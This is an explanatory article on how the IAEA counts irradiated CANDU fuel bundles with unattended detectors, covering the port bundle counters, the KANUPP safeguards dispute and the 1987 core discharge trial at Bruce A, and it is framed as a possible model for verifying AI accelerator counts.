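# Unattended radiation counters for nuclear fuel, and whether they are a model for counting AI accelerators

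## How CANDU reactors are refuelled and why inspectors count the bundles

A CANDU (Canada Deuterium Uranium) reactor is a nuclear power reactor that runs on natural uranium and uses heavy water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Unlike most power reactors, it is refuelled while running. Twenty-six operate worldwide, 17 of them in Canada, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Nuclear in Canada* (2026).

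Inside a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Irradiated fuel leaves a CANDU reactor's core nearly every day, too often for an inspector to attend each time. The IAEA therefore relies on unattended monitoring, in which radiation detectors under its control record continuously and count the fuel as it passes, with no inspector present.

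People who design international agreements on AI face a similar problem. They want to verify, without stationing inspectors on site, how many accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) enter and leave a data center. The CANDU counters already count fuel bundles this way, in plants whose owners might have a reason to falsify the count.

### The path of a fuel bundle

CANDU fuel comes in bundles, which are short cylinders of uranium-filled rods. A bundle is about the size of a fireplace log, half a metre long and a tenth of a metre across, and weighs about 24 kg, of which some 20 kg is uranium, according to the Nuclear Waste Management Organization's backgrounder *Canada's used nuclear fuel* (2024). The core of the CANDU 6, a model that several countries have built, has 380 horizontal channels that hold 12 bundles each, for a total of 4,560, according to the *C6 Technical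 Summary*.

The station stores new bundles from the fabrication plant. The operator loads them through the fresh-fuel port into a fuelling machine, which acts as the charging machine. It travels to one face of the reactor and attaches to the end of a channel, while a second machine, the discharge machine, attaches to the opposite end. Both machines raise their internal pressure to match the coolant's and open the channel. The charging machine then pushes new bundles in, and the same number of irradiated bundles come out into the discharge machine. The IAEA's *Design Measures to Facilitate Implementation of Safeguards at Future Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1998), a guide for reactor designers, gives four, six or eight bundles as a typical charge. The machines replace the plugs that close the channel and detach. The discharge machine carries its load to the spent-fuel port, where the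 bundles pass into a reception bay and then into the storage bay, a pool with room for at least ten years of discharged fuel. Older fuel moves to dry canisters at the same site.

All this happens by remote control inside shielded vaults. At stations with several reactors, the fuelling machines ride on trolleys through tunnels that connect the reactors with a central storage area. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (1990), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA, reports that operators load new fuel into some channels from one face of the reactor and into others from the opposite face. Irradiated bundles therefore come out on both sides, which matters for monitoring.

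A light-water reactor, the type that most countries use, is much easier to watch than a CANDU, which has no lid to seal and no clear water to look through. Its whole core sits in one pressure vessel, and the operator has to shut the reactor down and take off the lid to reach the fuel. Operators do this at long intervals and move many fuel assemblies each time. An inspector can seal the closed vessel and check months later whether the seal is broken. When the vessel is open, the fuel moves under clear water, where cameras and inspectors can see it directly. Whitlock and Trask (2011), in *Operational Transparency*, point out that unauthorised access between planned outages would be obvious even to outsiders, since the reactor would have to stop.

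### How many bundles make a bomb's worth

*Proof-of-Principle Measurements* puts the flow at 55 to 65 bundles per reactor per week, which would replace a core of 4,560 bundles in 70 to 83 weeks. The weekly figure may be low for Canada today. Reilly (2024), in *Nuclear Fuel Waste Projections in Canada*, reported that the country's stock of used bundles had grown by about 74,550 since the previous year's report, and the Canadian Nuclear Association counted 19 Canadian power reactors at around that time. That averages about 75 bundles per reactor per week, or more per operating reactor if some of the 19 were shut down for refurbishment.

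How much of this flow would matter to a weapons programme? The IAEA works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. Boczar, Rogers and Lister (2010), in *Considerations in Recycling Used Natural Uranium Fuel from CANDU Reactors in Canada*, give the plutonium content of used CANDU fuel as about 3.7 grams per kilogram of heavy element, depending on how long the fuel has burned. With 20 kg of uranium in a bundle, the sum is short:

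- 3.7 g/kg × 20 kg ≈ 74 g of plutonium per bundle
- 8,000 g ÷ 74 g ≈ 108 bundles per significant quantity
- 108 bundles ÷ 65 per week ≈ 1.7 weeks; 108 ÷ 55 ≈ 2.0 weeks

This result roughly agrees with the IAEA's estimate of 100 to 120 bundles. One reactor discharges a significant quantity in two weeks or a little less, or in ten days at 75 bundles a week. The plutonium is reactor grade, which means it contains less of the isotope plutonium-239 than weapon builders prefer, but the 8 kg threshold applies to all isotopes together.

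In a light-water reactor, about two irradiated assemblies hold the same 8 kg of plutonium. To get that much from a CANDU, somebody would have to remove about a hundred bundles out of thousands, each light enough for two people to lift if it were not so radioactive. A single bundle holds less than one percent of a significant quantity, so inspectors have to worry about a small loss that goes on for a long time.

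The IAEA's timeliness goal is the time within which it wants to detect a diversion. It is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, which is weeks or months depending on the material's form. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, one month for plutonium in fresh fuel, which needs less processing, and a year for natural uranium. In three months, a reactor that discharges 60 bundles a week sends out 780, containing about seven significant quantities of plutonium. To divert one significant quantity in that time, someone would have to get 108 bundles past the counters, or 14 percent of the flow. Spread over a year, the share falls to about 3.5 percent, or roughly one bundle in 29. These percentages roughly indicate how reliable a counter has to be. Occasional random misses would be a nuisance, since each discrepancy needs an explanation,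 but misses that the operator could predict and repeat would be far more serious, even at a rate of a few percent.

### Counting against a declaration

The IAEA calls a power station an "item facility", meaning that its nuclear material is held in identifiable units that normally stay intact while on the site. Inspectors can therefore verify the material by item counting. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder or solution has no such units, so inspectors must weigh, sample and assay the material, with a measurement error at every step. Whitlock and Trask place the CANDU between these two types of facility because it has discrete items but moves small numbers of them every day.

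Counting bundles does not measure the uranium or plutonium in them. The fabrication plant declares the uranium in each new bundle, and the IAEA verifies that amount at the plant or at the reactor. But the operator calculates the plutonium in a spent bundle from the bundle's history in the core. A count of 108 bundles therefore represents 8 kg of plutonium only if the bundles are whole and the calculation is sound.

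A count means little until it is compared with the operator's records. If a detector registers 62 bundles in a week, inspectors need to know whether the operator also recorded 62 or only 58. The operator keeps an account of the fuel that arrives, moves and leaves, and reports the inventory and its changes to the IAEA through a national authority. This account is called the declaration. Inspectors compare it with the independent record from their own instruments. If an event appears in only one of the two records, a planned procedure to restore confidence begins, which can end with a check of the entire inventory. The IAEA calls such a check "an expensive task which should be avoided".

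The comparison also has to hold between inspections, which requires continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the items inspectors have already verified have not been moved, swapped or altered. This record is important at a CANDU because inspectors cannot examine the bundles in the core. They can check a bundle before it goes in and resume tracking it when it comes out. A gap in the record, even an accidental one such as a camera failure, counts as a possible safeguards problem, and inspectors may have to verify the stored fuel again, bundle by bundle. For this reason CANDU stations often have two or more devices that serve the same function.

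### Where the instruments stand

The 1998 guide describes two ways to cover the core. At some CANDU 6 reactors, four cameras record the reactor faces and the routes of the fuelling machines, and four yes/no monitors cover the new-fuel and auxiliary ports. The alternative is a core discharge monitor, a set of neutron and gamma detectors near the reactor faces that registers irradiated fuel as it leaves a channel. Both arrangements have a bundle counter at the way into the bay, and cameras and seals beyond it. Whitlock and Trask's diagram of typical CANDU equipment has all of these devices together. Along the path of the fuel they line up like this:

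| Place | Instrument | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New-fuel and auxiliary ports | Yes/no monitors | A sign that irradiated fuel has gone out through an opening where none should pass |
| Reactor faces | Core discharge monitor | A count of irradiated bundles at the moment they leave the core |
| Reactor faces and machine routes | Cameras | A visual record of the fuelling machines' movements |
| Spent-fuel port and transfer path | Bundle counter | A count of bundles and their direction of travel, with evidence that each is irradiated |
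| Reception and storage bays | Cameras | A record of anything that comes up through the water surface |
| Stacks of stored bundles | Seals | Proof that nobody has opened a stack since an inspector closed it |

The two counters are more useful together because inspectors can compare their counts. If the core discharge monitor registers eight bundles and the bundle counter later registers eight, the fuel has very probably followed its normal route. If the bundle counter registers only six, two bundles have gone somewhere else or are still in a machine, and inspectors can ask the operator where they are. The yes/no monitors can be much simpler because no bundles are expected to pass through their ports.

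After passing the bundle counter, the bundles go into storage bays. The walls of the bays and the surface of the water form a closed boundary, and cameras cover the whole surface. Operators store the bundles on trays, which they pile into stacks. Each full stack receives an IAEA cover and seals within three months of its bundles passing the counter. An inspector supervises the work and records the signature of each seal, and inspectors can check the seals under water by ultrasound. If a camera or the bundle counter later fails, the IAEA can re-establish the sealed part of the inventory by checking the seals, without measuring every bundle again.

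This layout follows a general rule in the 1998 guide that the barriers around nuclear material should have as few openings as possible. The IAEA installs a device on the normal route to account for what passes. Even a perfect counter at the spent-fuel port would prove very little if fuel could leave by an unwatched route, so the IAEA assesses every other opening and puts a seal or surveillance device on any that fuel could credibly go through. Inspectors also visit during construction to make sure that the building has no concealed routes.

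The guide also assumes that somebody may try to defeat the instruments. It recommends placing a detector as close as possible to the fuel, where the signal is strong and hard to imitate, or keeping it within a camera's field of view. A detector sensitive enough to register ordinary background radiation gives further protection, because cutting its cable makes that low, steady reading disappear.

### Why cameras, seals and surprise visits were not enough

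Before the IAEA had a core discharge monitor, the obvious way to safeguard a multi-reactor station was the classical combination of cameras and seals at strategic places and short-notice random inspections. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements* explains why its team looked for an alternative. There were many irradiated bundles, the fuel had many possible ways out between the reactors and storage, and reviewing images, verifying seals and staging inspections would have taken a great deal of staff time.

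At the paper's rate, a station with four reactors discharges 220 to 260 bundles a week, or a significant quantity about every three days. The 1998 guide mentions one frame a minute as a possible setting for a safeguards camera. Four cameras at that setting take more than half a million pictures of one reactor in three months, and somebody has to match the relevant ones with the operator's refuelling records. Triggering the cameras by motion would cut the number, though a reactor that refuels daily has a lot of legitimate motion. The pictures also show only where a fuelling machine went, not how many bundles were inside it.

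A radiation detector at the reactor face produces a signal when fuel comes out and little data to review otherwise, so it was expected to save much of this labour. But Whitlock and Trask wrote in 2011 that the IAEA considered CANDU reactors sufficiently safeguarded only at greater expense than other designs, because it still had to verify daily fuel movements and frequent transfers to dry storage. Remote monitoring and less frequent inspections had already brought significant savings by then. Even so, three IAEA staff members, Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, reported in *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (2021) that data from CANDU stations still accounted for a large fraction of the inspectors' verification work.

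## Bundle counters at the storage-bay port

Engineers put the first automatic counters at the spent-fuel port. At a CANDU 6, the fuelling machine's ram pushes bundles through this port in pairs into the ladle of an elevator. The bundles pass through air, with no water to weaken the gamma rays, so detectors close to the port get a strong signal from each pair.

The idea predates the instrument that the IAEA came to use. *An Irradiated Fuel Bundle Counter* (Campbell and Todd, 1975) described a prototype from Sandia Laboratories in the United States that could run unattended and had methods for protecting its data. Canadian engineers later developed a counter for the CANDU 6, then usually called the 600 MW CANDU. *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) reported tests of their prototype, which used four Geiger counters and a microprocessor.

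### How four detectors give a count and a direction

A Geiger counter is a gas-filled tube under high voltage. When a gamma ray knocks electrons loose inside the tube, it sets off a brief avalanche of charge, which the electronics count as one pulse. The pulses are all about the same size whatever the ray's energy, so they show how much radiation arrives but not what emitted it. This is nearly enough for counting bundles, because an irradiated bundle at close range raises the pulse rate far above the background. The processor only has to check whether each tube's pulse rate is above a threshold.

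A single tube would detect something radioactive going past but not its direction. With several tubes, the processor can work out the direction from the order in which they respond. Allen and Stirling describe their four tubes as "strategically placed", which need not mean a straight row. The following example uses a row because it is the easiest case to follow, and the distances are assumed.

Suppose tubes A, B, C and D stand 30 cm apart, with A nearest the fuelling machine and D nearest the bay. Shielding around each tube lets it respond only to a bundle directly in front of it. Write 1 for a tube above its threshold and 0 for a tube below it. A bundle is 50 cm long, so on its way to the bay it reaches B before it has left A, and it leaves A before it reaches C. The pattern changes by one tube at a time:

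0000 → 1000 → 1100 → 0100 → 0110 → 0010 → 0011 → 0001 → 0000

At any point in this sequence, only two next patterns are legitimate, one for a bundle that keeps going and one for a bundle that backs up. The processor can therefore track a bundle through the port step by step and flag a pattern that does not fit.

| What happens at the port | Patterns, in the order A to D | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
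| A bundle enters the bay | 1000, 1100, 0100, 0110, 0010, 0011, 0001, 0000 | One in |
| A bundle returns towards the reactor | 0001, 0011, 0010, 0110, 0100, 1100, 1000, 0000 | One out |
| A bundle gets as far as C and backs out | 1000, 1100, 0100, 0110, 0100, 1100, 1000, 0000 | No change, incomplete passage |
| A bundle enters while tube B is dead | 1000, 0000, 0010, 0011, 0001, 0000 | One in, fault at B |
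| A and D respond together, B and C stay silent | 1000, 1001, 0001, 0000 | No count, anomaly |

The dead-tube case shows why four detectors are better than two. With B dead, the other three still respond in the order A, C, D, so the bundle can still be counted. The count is less certain, though, because the record would look much the same if one object had approached A and withdrawn and a second had then passed C and D. The last row is a more serious problem, because a single bundle cannot trigger A and D without also triggering the two tubes between them. Either two tubes have failed or there are two separate sources of radiation at the port, and somebody might be holding one of them up to a detector to imitate fuel. No rule in the software can determine which explanation is right, so an inspector would have to investigate.

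The same row of tubes can also distinguish one bundle from two. It measures 90 cm from A to D. A single bundle covers at most two tubes at once, while two bundles end to end are a metre long and briefly cover all four. The pattern 1111 therefore means more than one bundle, however fast the ram moves. In general, for a bundle of length *L* and a spacing *s* between tubes, the method works if

*L*/2 < *s* < 2*L*/3

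or between 25 and about 33 cm for a CANDU bundle. Below the lower limit a single bundle could cover three tubes, and above the upper limit a pair could not cover all four. Three bundles in a string would also give 1111, only for longer, and the processor would then need to know the speed of the ram.

In practice, gamma radiation spreads and scatters, so every tube registers something while a bundle is near the port. If the threshold is too low, neighbouring tubes respond together and their order becomes hard to read. If it is too high, the processor may miss a weakly radioactive bundle, such as one that has been out of the core for years. A fresh bundle gives off so little gamma radiation that a counter set for spent fuel would miss it. That matters little here, because a fresh bundle contains no plutonium, but it means that the instrument counts strong gamma sources, and the inspector has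 to infer that they are fuel.

### The 1979 tests

Allen and Stirling ran their prototype on a rig that simulates the movement of fuel bundles through the port. They reported the results and the detection limits they expected from the finished counters. They also showed printed logs of bundle movements like those the IAEA would receive, and demonstrated the features intended specifically for safeguards.

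A simulator is good for testing the decoding because engineers can repeatedly stop a bundle halfway, reverse it or send the next one too soon, which station operators would not want done with real fuel. But success in a simulator is weaker evidence of long-term reliability, because heat, radiation and power failures affect the electronics in a working station in ways that a short test may not reproduce.

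The printed log was a sensible choice for an instrument that nobody watches. If the only record is a total, and it is two bundles higher than the operator's, an inspector who arrives weeks later doesn't know which transfers to check. With a list of separate movements, the inspector can find the transfer on which the two records disagree.

The counters were also to be tamper-indicating, a more modest aim than making them tamper-proof. Someone may be able to open the equipment or interfere with a signal, but should not be able to do so without leaving a trace. An unattended counter needs this protection because the operator has physical access to it between inspections.

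Allen and Stirling expected the counters to establish the inventory of irradiated fuel in the storage bay. This asks more of an instrument than detecting a single transfer, because the inventory is a running balance:

bundles in the bay = opening stock + bundles in − bundles returned − bundles sent to dry storage

This sum requires a counter that senses direction. If 60 bundles enter the bay in a week and 2 go back, the bay has gained 58, but a counter that cannot sense direction would register 62.

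Errors also stay in the balance until somebody finds them, so a counter that looks accurate over one week can still be inadequate as the only record of a bay. At 60 bundles a week, a reactor discharges 3,120 a year. A counter that missed one bundle in a thousand would be about 3 short after a year and 31 short after ten, which is less than a third of the roughly 108 bundles that together contain one significant quantity of plutonium. If it missed one in a hundred, it would be 312 short after ten years, or nearly three significant quantities. These error rates are hypothetical, and the totals assume that nobody corrects the balance in that time.

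The remedy is to check the stock itself from time to time, which is difficult when thousands of bundles lie in tightly packed stacks under water. A 1988 report, *Verification of CANDU-Type Spent Fuel Bundles Without Fuel Movement*, proposed methods that would leave the stacks in place. In its first tests, optical devices counted the bundles, and radiation instruments checked qualitatively that they were what the operator had declared. Checking the stock this way could correct an accumulated error in the port count, but not identify the transfer in which it occurred.

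### Fitting the counters into real stations

The engineers who designed the counters had little control over where the counters would have to operate. Stirling, Allen and Shorey found in *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program* that the design of the fuel-handling equipment strongly influences both the cost and the effectiveness of a safeguards system.

A CANDU 6 has a bundle counter for each spent-fuel port, so every port added to the design means another set of detectors and cables to install, protect and maintain. The machinery also determines which sequences are normal. A ram that always pushes a pair of bundles in the same direction produces very few legitimate patterns, and the processor can treat everything else as suspect. Many more patterns are legitimate if the equipment lets bundles pause, reverse or travel in strings of varying length, which gives a diverter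 more ordinary events to imitate and inspectors more harmless ones to explain.

The original design of Bruce B, a 3,000 MW station with several reactors in Ontario, made no provision for IAEA equipment. Ironside and Gordon (1985), in *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B*, describe how the IAEA had a counter installed shortly before the station's first criticality, when a reactor first sustains a chain reaction. It was the IAEA's first retrofit of this kind at a multi-unit CANDU. The IAEA was responsible for the whole project, which also involved the designers at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the manufacturers, several contractors, the utility and the regulator.

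Most of the difficulty Ironside and Gordon describe was in scheduling, because the installers had to fit their work into the start-up of a very large power station. They report that the installers managed this and that the IAEA demonstrated the counter's capability and performance. Ironside worked for Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the station, so this assessment comes from inside the project. It is good evidence that a retrofit is feasible, but weaker evidence of how often the counter erred afterwards.

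Installing a counter before a station starts up has two advantages. The station has no irradiated fuel yet, so workers can still enter rooms that will later be too radioactive. The opening stock in the running balance is also known to be exactly zero. At an older station, inspectors must first establish how many bundles are already in the bay, and any mistake in that figure carries over into every later one.

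By 1987 the IAEA had spent-fuel bundle counters in most CANDU reactors, according to a conference paper of that year, *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer*. The paper says bundles sometimes go back from the storage bay to the reactor and that, for safeguards purposes, the counter should detect and record those too, so recognising a reverse sequence was useful in practice. It attributes the detection and deterrence of diversion to inspection, unattended surveillance and bundle accounting together, and does not claim that the counter alone achieves them.

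### The dispute over KANUPP

In the early 1980s the IAEA tried to install bundle counters at the Karachi Nuclear Power Project (KANUPP), although Pakistan did not want them. KANUPP is a 137 MW heavy-water reactor that Pakistan bought from Canada and completed in 1972. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to inspect all of its nuclear plants, but it did inspect KANUPP because Canada had made inspections a condition of the sale.

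For the first eight years the accounting was simple. As Spector (1984), in *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, explains, all the fuel came from Canada, so the IAEA knew how much Pakistan had received. Inspectors added up the fresh fuel and the spent fuel at the site, made allowance for what was in the reactor, and compared the sum with the shipments:

bundles received = fresh + in the core + spent

Canada stopped supplying fuel in 1976, when Pakistan refused to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In September 1980 Pakistan announced that it had finished its own plant for making KANUPP fuel. It did not allow the IAEA to monitor the plant, so only Pakistan knew the figure on the left side of the equation.

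An example with invented numbers shows how this affected the accounting. Suppose Canada shipped 5,000 bundles, and all are accounted for, with 300 in the fresh store, 2,300 in the core and 2,400 in the bay. Now suppose the operator loads 100 undeclared bundles from the domestic plant, irradiates them for a while, and removes them by a route that no instrument covers. The declared bundles still add up to 5,000. The inspectors could correctly count every bundle they were shown and still have no way of knowing about the other 100.

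Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN General Assembly on 10 November 1981 that he had raised the problem with the IAEA's Board of Governors in September (record of the *50th Plenary Meeting*, 1981). He said that for reactors refuelled while running, the IAEA would "in a few cases" be unable to give the necessary assurance of independent verification until certain technical measures were in place. He named no country and said he was "not, I repeat not, reporting any diversion or any act of non-compliance".

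In the same speech, Eklund said that five years of statistical analysis had revealed no discrepancy pointing to the diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material. The two statements are compatible because an analysis of declared material can find no discrepancy even when undeclared bundles pass through the same reactor. The IAEA could not rule out such undeclared bundles.

Journalists soon identified the country. In December 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax* quoted people who had attended the 17 September board meeting and took Pakistan to be the main target. Spector also names Pakistan and calls the finding the first of its kind in the IAEA's history, though he dates Eklund's report to October. The IAEA's record of its 1982 General Conference shows that Finland expressed concern about the same admission,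 again without naming a country. Some unease predated the fuel plant. The archive summary of *IAEA Safeguards in Pakistan*, a 1978 cable from the US Embassy in Austria, mentions "troubling bits of information" from an IAEA official about the situation in Pakistan.

The IAEA already had cameras at KANUPP. According to the Christian Science Monitor, these were adapted 8 mm film cameras in sealed boxes, and they watched the storage pond and a decontamination bay. They were mounted in pairs, one with a wide-angle lens and one with a telephoto, and each took a picture every eight to ten minutes, or 144 to 180 a day. After the September 1980 announcement, the IAEA asked for much more, and the newspaper reported the following requests and replies.

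| What the IAEA wanted | Pakistan's position in late 1981 |
|---|---|
| Bundle counters | Refused in October, by one report; willing in November to "consider" them |
| An extra camera at the spent-fuel bay, and new positions for existing cameras | Objected to the extra camera; experts could discuss moving the others |
| Two new sets of cameras in the maintenance area for the fuelling machine | Insisted that surveillance must not upset normal operations there |
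| A different stacking of the trays in the pond | Refused |
| Permission to take film to Vienna for checking | Refused, on the ground that it might reveal industrial secrets |
| Much more frequent inspections | Accepted some increase; agreed to discuss more |

Pakistan had made other concessions by then. It accepted some extra cameras and radiation dosimeters, and it installed a closed-circuit video system around the bay. In refusing the rest, its officials asked why the IAEA was singling them out when they had kept to their 1971 agreement and India also made its own fuel. IAEA officials replied that India would cooperate only in tandem with Pakistan. Pakistan was also being asked to accept an instrument that, according to the newspaper, was still being tested in Canada. These were reasonable points about fairness and what the agreement required, but they did not address the technical objection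 that the old arrangement had relied on Canada's shipping figures, which no longer covered all the fuel.

Bundle counters would have closed one obvious gap, because they record continuously, while an operator can move a good deal of fuel in the eight or ten minutes between two pictures. If undeclared bundles had gone through the port into the bay, the count would have exceeded the declared number. If irradiated bundles had come back out that way, the counter would have registered the reverse sequence. But it would have registered nothing if a fuelling machine had carried bundles to the maintenance area and somebody had unloaded them there, which is presumably why the IAEA wanted cameras in that area. Together, the counters and cameras would have made it harder to remove undeclared fuel unnoticed, but the IAEA could not have used them to work out how much of it Pakistan was making.

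A count also would not have settled the argument over "short burns", because a bundle adds one to the count whether it has been in the core for a month or a year. Fuel that spends only a short time in the core contains less plutonium, but the plutonium is better suited to weapons. An Indian diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that there was evidence of short burns at KANUPP, and Munir Khan, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme, denied it.

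The evidence that Pakistan diverted fuel is thin. Spector cites press reports from September 1981 that American officials were looking into "anomalies" at the reactor, including a high failure rate among the surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. The equipment failures are ambiguous evidence because the climate could also explain them. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the cameras needed silica gel to keep them from breaking down in the coastal heat and humidity, and Pakistan had agreed to its use. An archive's summary of the CIA's *Warning Report* of 20 August 1981 refers to an IAEA report that Pakistan had diverted plutonium. But Eklund explicitly denied in November that he was reporting any diversion, and his denial deserves more weight because it is a first-hand statement by the head of the IAEA.

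In November 1982 Pakistan agreed to let most of the new equipment be installed, according to Spector, and in March 1983 the IAEA considered itself able to safeguard the reactor properly again. "Most" may or may not include the bundle counters.

About thirty months had passed since the fuel plant was announced, and new instruments could not show what had happened in that time. Spector therefore estimated how much plutonium Pakistan could have diverted at worst. The reactor had reportedly run only intermittently until September 1982, the domestic plant had reportedly made only trivial amounts of fuel, and the existing safeguards, though imperfect, would have blocked some diversion routes. In normal operation KANUPP produced 24 kg of plutonium a year, enough by his estimate for three or four weapons. He thought it improbable that Pakistan had diverted enough for more than one or two, if it had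 diverted any. The openly declared use of domestic fuel began slowly. The first Pakistani test bundle came out of the reactor in 1984, and the core was not made up entirely of Pakistani bundles until 1990.

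## The 1987 trial at Bruce A of counting fuel as it leaves the core

A counter at the storage-bay port cannot count fuel that leaves by another route, such as through the maintenance area at KANUPP. A detector near the reactor face could count fuel before the fuelling machine can take it anywhere else. But counting is much harder in the reactor vault, because the detectors have to work several metres from the fuel, close to a running reactor, while a machine full of irradiated bundles moves around them.

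In the summer of 1987, a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA tried this at Unit 3 of Bruce A, a multi-reactor station in Ontario. According to *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor*, the team wanted to know whether radiation from discharged fuel gives an unambiguous signal, and whether inspectors could use it to count the pushes from a reactor face. A push is one step of refuelling, and at Bruce A each push discharged two fuel bundles.

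The idea came from a feasibility study for a different instrument, a reactor power monitor. That study had reported gamma rays with energies above 7 million electronvolts (MeV) near the external pipes of the reactor's heat-exchange system. These rays would be useful for measuring power, but they complicate fuel monitoring because they fill part of the vault with energetic radiation even when no fuel is moving.

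### Detectors with an energy threshold

The main detectors in the trial turned gamma rays into neutrons and counted the neutrons. A gamma ray with enough energy can knock a neutron out of an atomic nucleus. The energy it needs is unusually low for beryllium and for deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in heavy water:

- gamma ray + beryllium-9 → beryllium-8 + neutron, above about 1.6 MeV
- gamma ray + deuterium → proton + neutron, above about 2.2 MeV

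A fission chamber inside the beryllium or the heavy water counts the neutrons. The chamber is a gas-filled detector, usually with a thin coating of uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments release far more charge in the gas than a gamma ray does, so the electronics can count neutrons even in intense gamma radiation.

The threshold excludes much of the radiation that would otherwise obscure the signal. Caesium-137 and cobalt-60, two common long-lived contaminants in nuclear plants, emit gamma rays of about 0.66 MeV and up to 1.33 MeV respectively, too weak to release neutrons from either material. A detector without a threshold would need very heavy shielding or more selective electronics to exclude them.

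The choice was also practical because the IAEA already had beryllium detectors, Los Alamos had used them during the clean-up of the Three Mile Island reactor, and every CANDU station has heavy water.

The team added ion chambers, some shielded and some not. These are gas-filled detectors whose current measures the surrounding gamma radiation. The most energetic gamma rays from discharged fuel fade quickly, but an ion chamber still responds to the radiation in the vault long after the reactor has shut down. Using different types of detector also makes the system harder to fool. If somebody held a cobalt-60 source near the equipment to imitate fuel, the current in an unshielded ion chamber would rise, but the source could not release any neutrons for the fission chambers to count, and an inspector could see the mismatch.

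### Five weeks on the fuelling trolley

The team mounted the detectors on the trolley that carries a fuelling machine between the reactors and storage. When the trolley was under the reactor, its bed was about 9 metres below the centre of the core. The electronics had to stay within 10 metres of the detectors, so they travelled on the trolley too, inside a lead shield that weighed nearly 1.4 tonnes. Batteries could run them for more than 24 hours without mains power.

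The system took a reading every 10 to 11 seconds and sent it by modem, over lines the station supplied, to a portable computer beside the refuelling console in the main control room. The detectors and electronics ran unattended for five weeks, long enough for almost 290,000 readings. But somebody presumably had to change the computer's floppy disk about once a day, because each disk held 0.7 megabytes and about 0.75 megabytes of readings arrived daily.

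Each reading contained data from only one threshold detector and one ion chamber, so comparisons between the beryllium and heavy-water detectors, or between the shielded and unshielded ion chambers, probably use data from different refuellings.

Mounting the detectors on the trolley was sensible for an experiment, because the same detectors could follow a load of fuel from the core to the storage port. It would be a poor arrangement for safeguards, because the detectors left the reactor whenever the trolley did. The trial could show what a push looks like in the data, but not whether a detector can cover one reactor face for months without a gap.

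### One refuelling, peak by peak

The paper uses the beryllium detector's readings to describe one complete refuelling. They start as the trolley enters the vault, where the detector registers about 1,300 counts per second with no fuel outside the core. This background comes from the reactor and changes with its power, as Howell, Eccleston and colleagues later found with data from a permanent monitor (*Application of Neural Network and Pattern Recognition Software to the Automated Analysis*, 1993).

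The discharge machine first removes the plugs from channel C-09, about 15 metres from the detectors, with no visible effect on the signal. Shortly before 4,000 seconds, the first push sends two bundles into the machine and the count rate rises to a sharp peak. Nine minutes later, a second push from the same channel produces a higher peak. The second pair had been nearer the middle of the core, where the neutron flux is higher, so its uranium had been splitting faster and it was more radioactive.

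The signal then rises and falls as the machine turns its magazine, a revolving store for bundles and plugs, to put the channel's plugs back. Whenever the machine stands still, the count rate falls smoothly as the fuel inside decays. Two more pushes follow at channel V-11, about 11 metres from the detectors, and then four at a third channel. The peaks from the third channel have small humps on their leading edges, because the fuelling procedure includes pulling the bundles slightly and pushing them back to make sure they are secure. The signal between peaks is much higher once the machine is full. The eight pushes discharged 16 bundles in about four hours.

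Inspectors later used permanent monitors in much the same way. According to Howell and colleagues, they counted the large spikes in a day's data and compared the total with the operator's declaration. They were counting pushes, and the number of pushes gives the number of bundles only if every push moves two.

The height of a peak is a poor check on that assumption. If the signal weakens with the square of the distance, a move from 15 metres to 11 metres strengthens it by a factor of

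(15 ÷ 11)² ≈ 1.9

By this simple estimate, one bundle from V-11 would produce almost the same peak as two equally radioactive bundles from C-09. Differences in radioactivity make the comparison harder. In *Automated Software Analysis of Nuclear Core Discharge Data*, Larson, Halbig and colleagues later tried to calculate where a discharge occurred from the spike heights at two detectors, but the data varied too much to give an exact position. An inspector would need to know the channel and something about the fuel's history to judge from a peak whether one bundle or two came out.

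### The large signal that was not a push

At about 19,000 seconds a very large signal appeared, which the team could not explain until the station's fuel-handling staff identified it as the discharge machine coming down from the reactor face to the trolley that held the detectors. The signal's rise paused about halfway while the machine moved from its positioning stage to the trolley's elevator. The elevator then lowered the machine to the trolley bed, and the machine and detectors travelled to the storage area together, 1 to 3 metres apart.

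Distance alone explains much of the effect. By the same inverse-square estimate, fuel produces about 13 times as much signal at 3 metres as at 11 metres, and about 120 times as much at 1 metre. The large signal therefore came from fuel that had already left the core. Software that counted every big rise as a discharge would have counted a push that never took place.

The record at the storage area was also hard to read without the operators. The magazine's rotation produced broad blocks of high counts. The first two pushes into the port appeared only as small bumps on top of these blocks, and the remaining pushes appeared as bumps between them. By then the fuel had been in the machine for about five hours. After the last push the count rate fell to zero, because the machine was empty and the detectors were no longer near the reactor. The pushes into the port were much less distinct than those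 at the core, so the trolley detectors would have been a poor substitute for a bundle counter at the port.

### How the team knew the signal came from fuel

The peaks were three to nine times as high as the continuum, the level from which they rose. Random variation could not plausibly have produced them. A 10-second reading at 1,300 counts per second contains 13,000 counts, and its normal statistical variation is the square root of that number, about 114, or less than 1 percent. The practical danger was mistaking some other movement in the vault for fuel leaving the core, as the large signal from the trolley showed.

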